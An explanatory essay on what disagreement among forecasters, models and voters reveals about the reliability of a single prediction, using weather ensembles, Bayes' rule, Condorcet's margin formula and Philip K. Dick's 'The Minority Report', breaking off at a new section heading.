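# Disagreement among predictors and how much confidence a single prediction deserves

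## Predictors, their errors and two kinds of doubt

When several people or machines answer the same question differently, their disagreement is evidence about how far to trust any one of them. For example, three weather services forecast tomorrow's noon temperature for the same town as 18, 20 and 25 degrees. A reader who has seen only the forecast of 20 will probably plan for 20, give or take a degree or two. How should seeing the other two forecasts change that reader's confidence?

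The other forecasts should lower the reader's confidence in the forecast of 20 degrees, partly because they can't all be close. The lowest and highest, 18 and 25, are 7 degrees apart, so at least one of them will be wrong by 3.5 degrees or more tomorrow. The forecast of 20 may still turn out exactly right, but a reader who had opened a different website would now be planning for 18 or 25 and would feel just as sure.

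Suppose instead that the services had given 20, 20 and 21. Such close agreement is often rightly reassuring, but all three may have started from the same faulty measurement and so be wrong together. Although disagreement proves that at least one answer is wrong, agreement alone doesn't prove that any of them is right.

A *predictor* is anything that gives an answer about an unknown fact, such as a person, a model, a sensor, a program, or one of the clairvoyant "precogs" in Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report". A set of predictors facing the same question is an *ensemble*, and each of them is a *member*. The *spread* is how much the members' numerical answers differ. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) measures it as a standard deviation around the ensemble's mean, according to its user guide page *ENS Mean and Spread*. For the three temperatures, the mean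 is 21, the distances from it are 3, 1 and 4, and the standard deviation is about 2.9 degrees. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Ensemble spread* defines it as the average difference from the mean, which here is about 2.7 degrees. Anyone can calculate either measure before the outcome is known.

A single forecast includes no measure of its own uncertainty. ECMWF's main ensemble has 50 members that start from slightly altered conditions and one "control" member that starts from unaltered ones. The control is more skilful on average than any of the 50, but ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* states that the control alone gives no estimate of how uncertain the forecast is.

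### Shared error and individual error

Say that tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 24 degrees. The three forecasts have missed by −6, −4 and +1. The average miss is −3, and what remains for each service after subtracting it is −3, −1 and +4. The common −3 is the *shared error*, and the remainders are the *individual errors*. (With only three members, some of that −3 may be luck, since individual misses seldom cancel exactly. A lasting common fault shows up only over many days.)

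Now suppose the temperature turns out to be 30. The misses become −12, −10 and −5, and the shared error grows to −9. The individual errors and the spread stay the same, because subtracting one forecast from another cancels whatever the two have in common. A reader who saw only the three forecasts the evening before could not have told which of the two shared errors to expect. A later section derives the exact relation between the spread and the members' errors, but the spread does not depend on the shared part.

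Predictors can come to share errors when forecasters read the same instruments, students learn from the same textbook, or programs learn from the same data. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which studies groups of forecasting language models, argues that when all predictors receive identical input, the same evidence drives all their errors. The errors therefore move together, and in the extreme case averaging the forecasts cancels none of them. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, divides the bias of a judge on a panel, such as a grant committee, into three parts: one common to all judges, one shared by the members of that panel, perhaps because they had the same training, and one specific to the judge. Each judgment also contains noise that differs from one occasion to the next. A bigger panel averages away the noise and the judges' individual biases, but the biases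 its members share remain in the verdict.

Two members' errors are *independent* when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose two forecasters each miss badly on one day in ten. Both miss badly on one day in a hundred if their errors are independent, but on one day in ten if their errors are wholly shared, in which case the second forecaster adds no protection. Most real pairs fall between these extremes. The usual measure is the correlation of their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together perfectly.

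Independence also depends on what one holds fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 estimation questions to 15 language models, hundreds of times each. On any single question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around that model's average answer, but the average was often far from the truth. Across the whole set of questions, the errors in one model's repeated answers were therefore very strongly correlated, which someone who checked only the scatter would have missed.

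### Stated confidence

Some predictors state how confident they are in an answer, as when a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the predictor is right. In the same rain example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days that get a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses.

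Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. Gopalan and Hu note that one may give 60% and the other 30% without contradiction, because each percentage is an average over a different collection of days. For example, one forecaster might watch only the barometer and the other only the wind. Suppose it rains on 60% of low-pressure days and on 30% of days with an east wind, and tomorrow will have both. Both forecasters are calibrated, but their disagreement shows that at most one of the two numbers can be the right chance for a day with low pressure *and* an east wind, and quite possibly neither is.

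Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a forecast at face value. Gopalan and Hu describe a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should take the umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast reaches 10%. Forecasts of 60% and 30% are both above 10%, so the disagreement between them doesn't change what this person should do.

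But a calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves more generally that a predictor that ignores its evidence and repeats the overall frequencies is calibrated, as is the best possible predictor. Calibration is also a property of averages. A model of disease risk can be calibrated for a whole population but badly wrong for the few patients with an unusual medical history, which gives those patients good reason to want a second opinion.

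### The coin and the toss

If you ask ten people for the chance that an ordinary coin will land heads, all ten will answer 50%. Their answers have zero spread, but each person is as unsure of the outcome as possible.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the predictor does not know but could in principle learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

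Spread among members responds to the epistemic kind. Suppose the coin is a trick coin that nearly always lands the same way up, and the ten people have heard conflicting rumours about which way. Five of them give heads a 95% chance and five give it 5%. The average is 50% again, as with the ordinary coin, but the doubt has a different make-up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, statisticians measure uncertainty by the variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the uncertainty of the averaged forecast splits exactly in two:

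variance at the average *p* = average of the members' *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* among the members

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat the first term on the right as the aleatoric part and the second as the epistemic part. The equation gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for the ordinary coin and 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025 for the trick coin. Someone who saw only the averaged forecast, which is 50% in both cases, could not tell that a single test toss would remove most of the uncertainty about the trick coin.

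McAfee and Barnes (2025) put the distinction into their title, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* They study forecasts of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. These forecasts are harder to make through the northern spring, whichever model is used, so a model that gives a vague forecast in that season may be a good model that correctly reflects how uncertain the outcome still is. A network can also give a sharp forecast even though it has learned little about conditions like the present ones.

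Whether a doubt counts as chance or as ignorance depends on what the analysis treats as knowable, so the border between the two kinds is less firm than their definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict how it would land better than chance. Doubt about the toss would then be epistemic.

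A more serious problem is that what a predictor "could in principle learn" is not always what it would learn from more data, though many researchers read the phrase that way. Young (2026) shows this with an example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Somebody flips a fair coin once and hides the result. Every training example comes from region A, where the answers are random and unrelated to the hidden coin. The question comes from region B, where the answer is the coin's result. More examples from A would teach a predictor nothing about that result, but a single example from B would reveal it. The doubt is entirely ignorance, yet well-trained members would all answer 50%. Young proves that under one common style of training, the disagreement among members shrinks to zero while the ignorance remains unchanged. Zero spread can therefore mean either that the members have learned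 all there is to learn or that they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

### Odds and Bayes' rule

Working out how much a second or third answer should change a belief takes one piece of probability theory. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse at 7-to-5 to win, which has 7 chances in 12 of winning and 5 in 12 of losing. Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

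odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* uses a medical test as an example. One patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness start at 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. After a positive result the odds are 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

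Suppose a second test with the same error rates also comes back positive. The effect on the probability depends on how the two tests' errors are related, which the results alone don't show. If the errors are independent among both the sick and the healthy, the odds triple again to 9:4, or 69%. If the laboratory ran the same spoiled sample twice, the second result was bound to match the first, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

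If the second, independent test comes back negative, it outweighs the first, because opposing results cancel only when they are equally strong evidence, and here a negative is stronger than a positive. A negative occurs in 10% of the sick and 70% of the healthy, a ratio of 1:7, so the odds of disease fall to 3:28. That is a probability of about 10%, half of what it was before either test.

### Where several answers come from

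Several answers to one question can come from different predictors, several versions of one model, or one predictor answering repeatedly. These sources are not interchangeable, although people often treat them as if they were.

Different predictors, such as rival weather services or language models from different companies, may use different data, methods and assumptions, and a fault in any of these can show up as disagreement. This is the best case, but the predictors' errors are still far from independent. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the errors of single answers from two different language models had a correlation of 0.591.

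Versions of one model share more errors than separately built models do. In a *deep ensemble*, engineers train the same neural network several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point and the order of the examples. The members can then disagree where the data don't settle the answer, but a mistake in the data affects all of them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tests such ensembles on car aerodynamics and crash simulations, and warns that members with very similar solutions give a narrow spread even when their common prediction is wrong. ECMWF's weather ensemble is similar in design. It runs one model from altered starting conditions and with altered physics, so its members reflect forecasters' doubts about today's weather and about parts of the model, but they all share the model's basic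 structure.

Repeated answers from one predictor are the easiest to collect. A user can ask a language model the same question ten times, and an engineer can run one network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. The spread of the answers shows how inconsistent the predictor is, but it doesn't reveal an error the predictor makes every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors in pairs of answers from the same language model. Similarly, averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

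The reader with forecasts of 18, 20 and 25 degrees therefore has to work out what the differences show about how wrong any one forecast is likely to be, and then decide what to do. The reader, or a machine in the reader's place, could take the average, go with the majority, look for another source, or put off the decision until someone knows more.

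## The three precogs and the meaning of a two-to-one vote

In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", published in January 1956, the police act on the majority prediction. Their agency, Precrime, arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. It relies on three precogs, Donna, Jerry and Mike, who see a week or two ahead and mutter about it all day without understanding any of it. Machinery records the muttering, compares the three accounts and prints a punched card with the names of the future criminal and, for a murder, the victim. The Army gets a duplicate of every card as a check on the police.

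The three accounts rarely match completely. When two agree, the machinery merges them into a *majority report*, and the police act on it. The third account is the *minority report*, which goes into storage with the rejected data.

John Anderton, who founded Precrime thirty years earlier and still runs it, finds his own name on a card predicting that he will murder Leopold Kaplan, a man he has never heard of. He goes into hiding, learns that only two of the three precogs predicted the murder, and sneaks back into the building to hear the tape of the third, Jerry. Jerry predicted that Anderton would learn of the murder prediction and therefore kill nobody. Anderton takes this as proof of his innocence, but later in the story he shoots Kaplan dead in front of a crowd.

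### The case for a third computer

Dick explains the reasoning behind the system in a radio bulletin that Anderton overhears in a hotel room. The announcer says that to check a computer, you feed the same data to a second computer of identical design. If the two answers differ, you can't tell which is right, so you add a third computer and trust the two that agree. The announcer says two computers are unlikely to arrive at "identically incorrect solutions".

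For long calculations this is a good argument, provided the computers err independently. Suppose each of two computers is wrong one time in ten, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of a hundred numbers. Both will be wrong in one case out of a hundred, but they will give the same wrong number in only one out of ten thousand. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong predictors always match, and the chance of a false agreement goes back up to one in a hundred. (Computers of identical design may also share a design fault, a problem for a later section.)

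### What the margin is worth

Suppose each precog answers the question "Will this person commit a murder this week?", is right with probability *p* = 0.9 whatever the truth is, and errs independently of the others. The majority of the three is then right 97.2% of the time, so the announcer is correct that three are better than one. But a police officer holding a card needs to know the probability that the accusation is true given the vote that actually occurred. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) distinguishes this from the probability that a majority will reach the truth, which describes the voting system in general.

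Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the second number. A precog says yes to 90% of future murderers and to 10% of everyone else, so each yes multiplies the odds of guilt by 9. Each no divides them by 9. One no therefore cancels one yes, and all that remains is the margin, the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes:

likelihood ratio of the vote = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^margin

A unanimous accusation has a margin of three and multiplies the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. A two-to-one accusation has a margin of one and multiplies them by 9, as one precog alone would. If the odds that this person will kill were 1 to 1,000 before the vote, a unanimous vote raises the probability to about 42% and a two-to-one vote raises it to about 0.9%. Police who acted on two-to-one votes at those odds would lock up more than a hundred innocent people for each murderer.

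The improvement from 90% to 97.2% comes entirely from the unanimous votes. The three precogs agree on 73% of all questions, and their common answer is right 99.9% of the time. They split on the other 27%, and there the majority is right 90% of the time, no more often than a single precog. These figures are much higher than those for someone the precogs have accused, because they are averages over all questions, most of which concern innocent people, whom the precogs usually clear.

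The formula for the margin goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, and List added the prior odds to it. Once the margin is known, neither the size of the panel nor the proportion voting yes matters. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. Under these assumptions the second vote is the stronger evidence because its margin is 14, even though the jury was almost evenly split. List also calculates that, with 90% accuracy and a prior probability of guilt of one in a thousand, it takes a margin of four to make guilt more likely than innocence, which three precogs can't produce even when they all agree, and a margin of six to reach 99%.

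### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the voters are equally accurate, that their accuracy is known, and that their errors are independent given the truth. It also assumes equal rates of false alarms and misses, which is a poor fit for Precrime. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, each precog would accuse a tenth of all innocent people every week.

List shows that when the two rates differ, the margin alone no longer determines how strong the evidence is. The table gives the factor by which each vote multiplies the odds of guilt under different assumptions.

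| Assumed errors of each precog | One precog, who says yes | Two say yes, one says no | All three say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false alarms, 10% misses | 9 | 9 | 729 |
| 1% false alarms, 10% misses | 90 | 818 | 729,000 |
| 10% false alarms, 1% misses | 9.9 | 1.1 | 970 |
| Same unknown accuracy for all, anywhere from 50% to 100% | 3 | 2.2 | 15 |

In the second row, the precogs seldom accuse the innocent, so a two-to-one vote is much stronger evidence than one accusation. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the vote raises the probability of murder to about 45%. In the third row, the precogs almost never overlook a murderer, so a single no is powerful evidence of innocence and nearly cancels the two accusations.

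The last row treats all accuracies between a coin toss and perfection as equally likely. Here a two-to-one vote deserves *less* confidence than a prediction from a single precog, because the split is a sign that the precogs may not be very accurate. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson work out the general case, in which the vote is evidence about the voters as well as the question, and find that the size of the panel then matters along with the margin.

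Nobody in the story could say which row would apply to Precrime. Anderton boasts that felonies are down by 99.8% and that there has been only one murder in five years. Those figures suggest that the precogs overlook few criminals, but they don't measure false alarms, since the police detain the accused before the predicted moment arrives. An agency that locked up enough people at random could also report very little crime. The one murder is, if anything, evidence of the precogs' accuracy, because they foresaw its time, place and victim and the police failed to stop it.

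The radio bulletin contains another hint that simple vote-counting doesn't fit the precogs. According to the announcer, the three seldom all agree, and the odd one out usually differs slightly about the time or place. On a yes-or-no question, three independent voters all agree at least a quarter of the time even if they are only guessing, and 73% of the time if each is 90% accurate. But the precogs produce detailed accounts, and somebody had to decide how much two accounts may differ before the machinery stops treating them as the same.

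### Two killings counted as one

Precrime's staff act on the majority without asking whether the precogs answered the same question, whether they had the same information, or whether the report would change the outcome. In Anderton's case, asking any one of these questions would have exposed the fault in the vote.

Anderton plays the tapes of Donna and Mike, expecting them to be identical. In Donna's account, Kaplan, a retired general, has Anderton kidnapped and demands that he disband Precrime or face the Army. The Senate refuses to help, and Anderton shoots Kaplan. In Jerry's account, Anderton knows of that prediction and leaves Kaplan alone because he wants to keep his job and his freedom. In Mike's, Anderton knows of both earlier reports. He realises that Kaplan means to use Jerry's report to discredit Precrime and bring back military rule, and kills him to prevent it.

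Donna answered the question "Will Anderton kill Kaplan if he hears no prediction?", Jerry answered "Will he do it if he hears Donna's?", and Mike answered "Will he do it if he hears Jerry's as well?" Their answers were yes, no and yes. All three could be right, just as a doctor can correctly predict that a patient will die without surgery and recover with it. Because the questions differed, Donna's and Mike's matching answers didn't confirm each other, and Jerry's didn't contradict them. As Anderton says afterwards, there were three minority reports. The machinery produced a majority only by dropping the conditions and keeping the one line that two of the accounts had in common.

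The three futures depend on what Anderton has read, and by the time he has read all the reports, only one is still possible. The fact that the killing happens in two of the three therefore doesn't show that it is fairly likely, as it would if the futures were equally likely alternatives.

Courts have faced a version of this problem. In *Schad v. Arizona*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1991) upheld a murder conviction although the jurors did not have to agree on how the crime had happened. The prosecutor had offered two theories, premeditated murder and a killing in the course of another felony, and Arizona counts both as first-degree murder. If six jurors had believed only the first theory and six only the second, neither theory would have had a majority, but the verdict would still have been unanimous because all twelve agreed that the defendant murdered the victim.

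Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority, limited the idea. *Alternative Theories of the Crime* (2023) quotes his remark that the Court would not allow a charge of assaulting "either X on Tuesday or Y on Wednesday", because those are separate acts. Donna and Mike agree on the killer and the victim, but they describe separate acts with different motives, and at most one of those acts can take place. Their disagreement is therefore closer to the charge Scalia ruled out than to the case of Schad's jury.

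The decision theorist Philippe Mongin used the phrase "spurious unanimity" for people who prefer the same option for different reasons, and argued that such agreement should carry less authority than agreement on both the option and the reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident. If each is confident of victory, their agreement rests on beliefs that cannot both be true.

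However, predictions that agree for different reasons can still support each other. If one forecaster predicts rain from the barometer and another from the wind, their reasons are compatible, and their agreement is better evidence than two readings of one barometer. Agreement is suspect when the reasons cannot both be true. A person who has both accounts can usually notice this quickly. Kaplan, reading the reports aloud at an Army rally, gets through Jerry's without difficulty but stammers when he starts on the other two, then drops his papers and runs.

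### Later reports and fuller information

The precogs also had unequal information. Jerry took Donna's report into account, and Mike took both earlier reports into account. This breaks the formula's assumption of independence, because Jerry would have given a different answer if Anderton had had no earlier report to react to. The unequal information also means that the precogs did not deserve equal weight.

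The patient from the previous section is such a case. One doctor has seen a positive test and puts the chance of disease at 43%. A second doctor has also seen a negative result from an independent test and puts it at 10%. Averaging the two would give about 26%, but the right figure is 10%, because the second doctor knows everything the first does. The doctors disagree only because the first hasn't seen the negative result.

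This suggests that the latest report should be trusted, and Anderton says as much at the end: Mike was correct because no later report invalidated his. But Anderton had already made a mistake by following this rule. When he first heard Jerry's tape, he concluded that it superseded the majority report, because Jerry had taken into account that Anderton would read the card, and he assumed the others had not. He didn't know that Mike's report was later still. A later report is more reliable only if the predictor has kept all the earlier information, used it properly and left out nothing that is still to come.

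Anderton could have made Mike's report wrong too. He listened to it before he went to the rally, so he could have changed his mind once more, and a fourth precog might have foreseen that. Mike's prediction came true because Anderton, knowing all three reports, still wanted to do what Mike had foreseen.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists worried about this kind of prediction long before Dick did. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so makes itself wrong. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences its own target. Such a prediction can become more or less accurate as a result. A website that predicts you will like a video puts it where you are more likely to click on it, while a forecast of light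 traffic draws drivers onto the road and makes traffic heavier.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether a public prediction can still come true after people have reacted to it. They and Herbert Simon, who was working on election forecasts, showed that it can, as long as the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. Suppose that Anderton has a 90% chance of killing Kaplan if he reads that the chance is zero, a 10% chance if he reads that it is 100%, and that his chance falls in a straight line between those two points. If the published forecast is 50%, his chance is also 50%. This forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that the reaction to it produces the outcome it describes.

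Precrime's cards give a yes or no, not a percentage. If Anderton did the opposite of whatever he read, either answer would be wrong once he read it. If each precog took the previous report into account, their answers would alternate between yes and no, and the "majority" would depend on when the police stopped asking. Adding more precogs would not help, because their disagreement would come from Anderton's reaction rather than from anything they had failed to see. Mike's report stayed correct because Anderton no longer cared most about staying free, so learning of the prediction did not deter him.

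A prediction that remains calibrated after publication may still be a poor one. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions for events that react to them, even when the reaction has sudden jumps. But the paper also shows that such predictions can explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, if people committed a crime with exactly the probability that the police announced, an announcement of 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss. An announcement of 0% would also be calibrated, and it would never be wrong because no one would commit the crime.

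### Was Anderton's case unique?

Anderton maintains that none of this threatens Precrime in general. He tells his wife Lisa that his case was special because he could see the card, and he later warns his successor that it could happen again only to another police commissioner. Lisa has doubts about the thousands of people in the detention camp. "Perhaps all of them would have reacted that way," she says, and suggests that the police could have told them the truth. Anderton answers that the risk would have been too great.

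Anderton and Lisa are partly talking about different things. Anderton is explaining why the reports diverged, and he has a fair case. An ordinary suspect never reads the card predicting his crime, so the precogs have no such reading to foresee and may all be describing the same future. If so, they are voting on the same question, and the arithmetic of the margin applies. Lisa is asking whether the police needed to lock these suspects up, and even a unanimous, accurate prediction of what a suspect will do *if nobody warns him* would not settle that. To answer her, the police would have to warn some suspects and see what they did.

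Access to the cards is also wider than Anderton admits. Kaplan learned from the Army's duplicate that he was going to be murdered, and he sent men to seize Anderton the same day. Anyone with friends in the Army might learn that a card names them as killer or victim. Anderton says minority reports have turned up "a great many times", but there is no sign that anyone checked how many of the rejected tapes resembled Jerry's.

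Modern writers on prediction mostly side with Lisa. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that all predictions about people are performative. That is too broad, because a forecast that nobody shares or uses changes nothing, which is why Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones. But the claim does fit Precrime, where a card can lead to an arrest even if the suspect never sees it.

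Kaplan goes too far in the opposite direction. He tells the rally that every report has invalidated itself, and that there would have been no crimes even without the arrests. The murder five years earlier contradicts this, since that killer stayed free and did what the precogs had foreseen. Kaplan's own death, about a minute after he makes the claim, also contradicts it.

### The film

Steven Spielberg's 2002 film leaves out the chain of reports. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Minority Report* entry, the film's Anderton has no minority report, and the film reverses Dick's moral. In the story Anderton kills to save Precrime, but in the film a corrupt director has killed to protect it, and the agency closes. The film's minority reports are simple dissents. A scientist explains, in dialogue quoted on TV Tropes, that one precog occasionally sees things differently and that such reports "are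 destroyed the instant they occur".

The film does keep the mistake of treating two events as one, but in a different form. Precrime's director hires a man to attack a woman, lets Precrime stop the attack, and then drowns her himself in exactly the same way. According to a speech quoted by Dirks in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, a technician takes the second vision for an "echo" of the first and erases it. This mistake removes a real murder from the files, whereas treating the two different killings that Donna and Mike predicted as one produced a false majority.

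## What the spread of numerical forecasts proves about their error

A prediction of murder is either right or wrong, but a forecast of 20 degrees can miss by half a degree or by ten. For numerical forecasts, an exact equation links the spread among an ensemble's members to their errors. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived it for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but it holds for any predictors. They called the spread the ensemble's *ambiguity*, so researchers call the equation the *ambiguity decomposition*.

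The derivation takes a few lines. Each member's error is its distance from the ensemble's average plus the error of that average:

forecast − truth = (forecast − average) + (average − truth)

Square both sides and take the mean over all members. The right side now has three terms: the mean squared distance from the average, which is the spread measured as a variance; the squared error of the average; and twice the mean product of the two brackets. This last term is zero, because the second bracket is the same for every member and distances from an average always add up to zero. For the forecasts of 18, 20 and 25 degrees from the first section, the average is 21 and the distances are −3, −1 and +4. Rearranging what remains gives the equation:

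squared error of the average = members' mean squared error − spread

The spread of the three forecasts is (9 + 1 + 16) / 3, or 8.67. The table gives the other terms for three possible temperatures the next day.

| Actual temperature | Members' mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 |
| 24 | 17.67 | 8.67 | 9 |
| 31 | 108.67 | 8.67 | 100 |

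The squared error of the average can't be negative, so the members' mean squared error can't be smaller than their spread. The evening before, a reader already knows that the three forecasts will have a mean squared error of at least 8.67, or a typical miss of at least 2.9 degrees. This floor applies to the members together, not to each one. The spread sets no upper limit, because the average may be wrong by any amount.

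Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that predictors that disagree widely always have high average error, though predictors that agree may also have high error. They used this to choose training examples for five small networks learning a function that jumps back and forth between two values. The networks received one new example at a time, either picked at random or chosen from 800 random candidates as the one on which they disagreed most. Choosing by disagreement led to significantly lower error and more consistent results.

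### Other averages and other measures of error

The equation also guarantees that the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' mean squared error. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain that people often cite this as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared errors and arithmetic averages. For example, on a day of 31 degrees, using the middle forecast of 20 instead of the average gives a squared error of 121, which is larger than the members' mean of 108.67.

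The equation also does not hold for absolute errors. If the temperature is 24 degrees, the three services miss by 3.67 degrees on average and their average forecast misses by 3, but if it is 31 degrees, both figures are 10. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on the actual temperature, so nobody can calculate it in advance. However, the services' average error is smallest when the temperature equals the middle forecast, so for these three it will be at least 2.33 degrees.

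Although the formula subtracts the spread, more disagreement doesn't by itself make the average more accurate. If the services had forecast 8, 20 and 35, their spread would be 122 instead of 8.67, but the average would still be 21, with the same error, because the members' mean squared error would have grown by exactly as much as the spread. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against simply maximising diversity, which many ensemble designers try to do. Extra disagreement helps only if the members' mean squared error grows by less than the spread.

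### Disagreement on yes-or-no questions

Imagine two radiologists who read the same 1,000 scans for signs of a tumour and disagree on 120 of them. Exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 120, so they have made at least 120 mistakes in 2,000 readings, or 6%. In general, two predictors that disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no questions have an average error rate of at least *d*/2:

average error rate = *d*/2 + share of questions on which both are wrong

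The second term on the right is the *co-failure rate*, which is how often every member of an ensemble is wrong on the same question. Like the error of the average temperature, it can't be calculated from disagreement. If both radiologists also overlook the same 200 tumours, their average error rate is 26%, but they still disagree on 12% of the scans. The 6% is again an average, since one of them may have made all 120 mistakes on the scans where they disagree.

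*Co-Validation*, by Madani, Pennock and Flake, gives a slightly higher minimum error rate for two models trained by the same method on separate random samples of data. If such a model gets a particular question wrong with probability *e*, the two disagree on it with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Averaging over easy and hard questions gives a minimum error rate of (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2, where *d* is the share of questions on which the models disagree. For 12% disagreement, the minimum is 6.4%. The same algebra gives a maximum of 93.6%, which is too high to be useful.

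Madani and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that ignores its data and always gives the same answer. Its models never disagree, however often they are wrong. In the researchers' tests on sorting newsgroup posts and several other tasks, disagreement tended to underestimate the error, though seldom by a wide margin. Disagreement gave better estimates than cross-validation, the standard method of testing a model on held-out examples, when the training examples were deliberately chosen. Those examples were harder than the cases the model would later be used on, so cross-validation overestimated its error.

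### What more members can remove

The equations so far describe a single day or a single batch of scans. To see what happens on average, write each member's error as a shared part plus an individual part. Let *C* be the variance of the shared part and *V* the variance of each individual part, and assume that all the parts are independent and average out to zero over many days. For an ensemble of *n* members:

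expected squared error of one member = *C* + *V*

expected spread = *V* × (1 − 1/*n*)

expected squared error of the average = *C* + *V*/*n*

As the first section explained, the shared part drops out of the spread. The factor (1 − 1/*n*) appears because each forecast is included in the average from which its distance is measured. For three forecasts, multiplying the spread by 3/2 corrects for this, so a spread of 8.67 gives an estimate of 13 for *V*.

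The next table assumes a shared error of typically 3 degrees (*C* = 9) and individual errors of typically 4 degrees (*V* = 16).

| Members | Expected spread | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 10.67 | 14.33 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 15.84 | 9.16 |

Averaging three forecasts rather than using one removes almost half of the squared error. But increasing the number of members from 100 to a million would reduce it by less than 0.16, because nearly all the remaining error is shared. If the shared error were typically 12 degrees instead of 3, every number in the last column would rise by 135 and the spread column would stay the same. Estimating *C* therefore requires comparing past averages with what happened.

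Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, give a slightly different form of this result for economics. They show that the uncertainty of economic forecasts equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance of the common shocks still to come. In the notation above, disagreement is *V* and the shocks are *C*. An oil embargo that starts after everyone has published a forecast is one such shock. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, note that even perfect forecasters would miss because of events like this. Forecasters can therefore share an error because of later events as well as a common fault, and the spread of their forecasts includes neither kind of error.

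Lahiri and Sheng conclude that how well disagreement stands in for uncertainty depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead the forecasts extend, since more shocks can arrive in two years than in a month. Disagreement can also be a small part of total uncertainty. Some surveys ask forecasters to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. The variance of the pooled forecast is then the average of the individual variances plus the disagreement between the forecasters' means, as with the coins in the first section. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) analyses inflation forecasts in which the individual variances made up nine-tenths of the total when inflation was at its target.

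The spread of forecasts can fall even as uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes forecasters who all rely on old data. As the data age, every forecast moves towards the same long-run average, so the forecasters agree more although each knows less. In the economic model of *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023), larger common shocks raise uncertainty and lower disagreement, while more noise in each forecaster's own information raises both. Growing agreement is therefore weak evidence that a question has become easier to forecast.

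Lahiri and colleagues argue that the uncertainty attached to the average forecast should be *C* + *V*, the uncertainty of a forecaster picked at random, partly because a policymaker should treat disagreement among experts as a warning. In the table's example, this gives a typical error of 5 degrees for the average of 100 members, although that average would miss by only about 3. The larger figure is right for someone who relies on a single forecaster. For someone who uses the average, it is too cautious if the individual errors are independent, but a sensible precaution if nobody has checked whether they are.

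### Disagreement in bits

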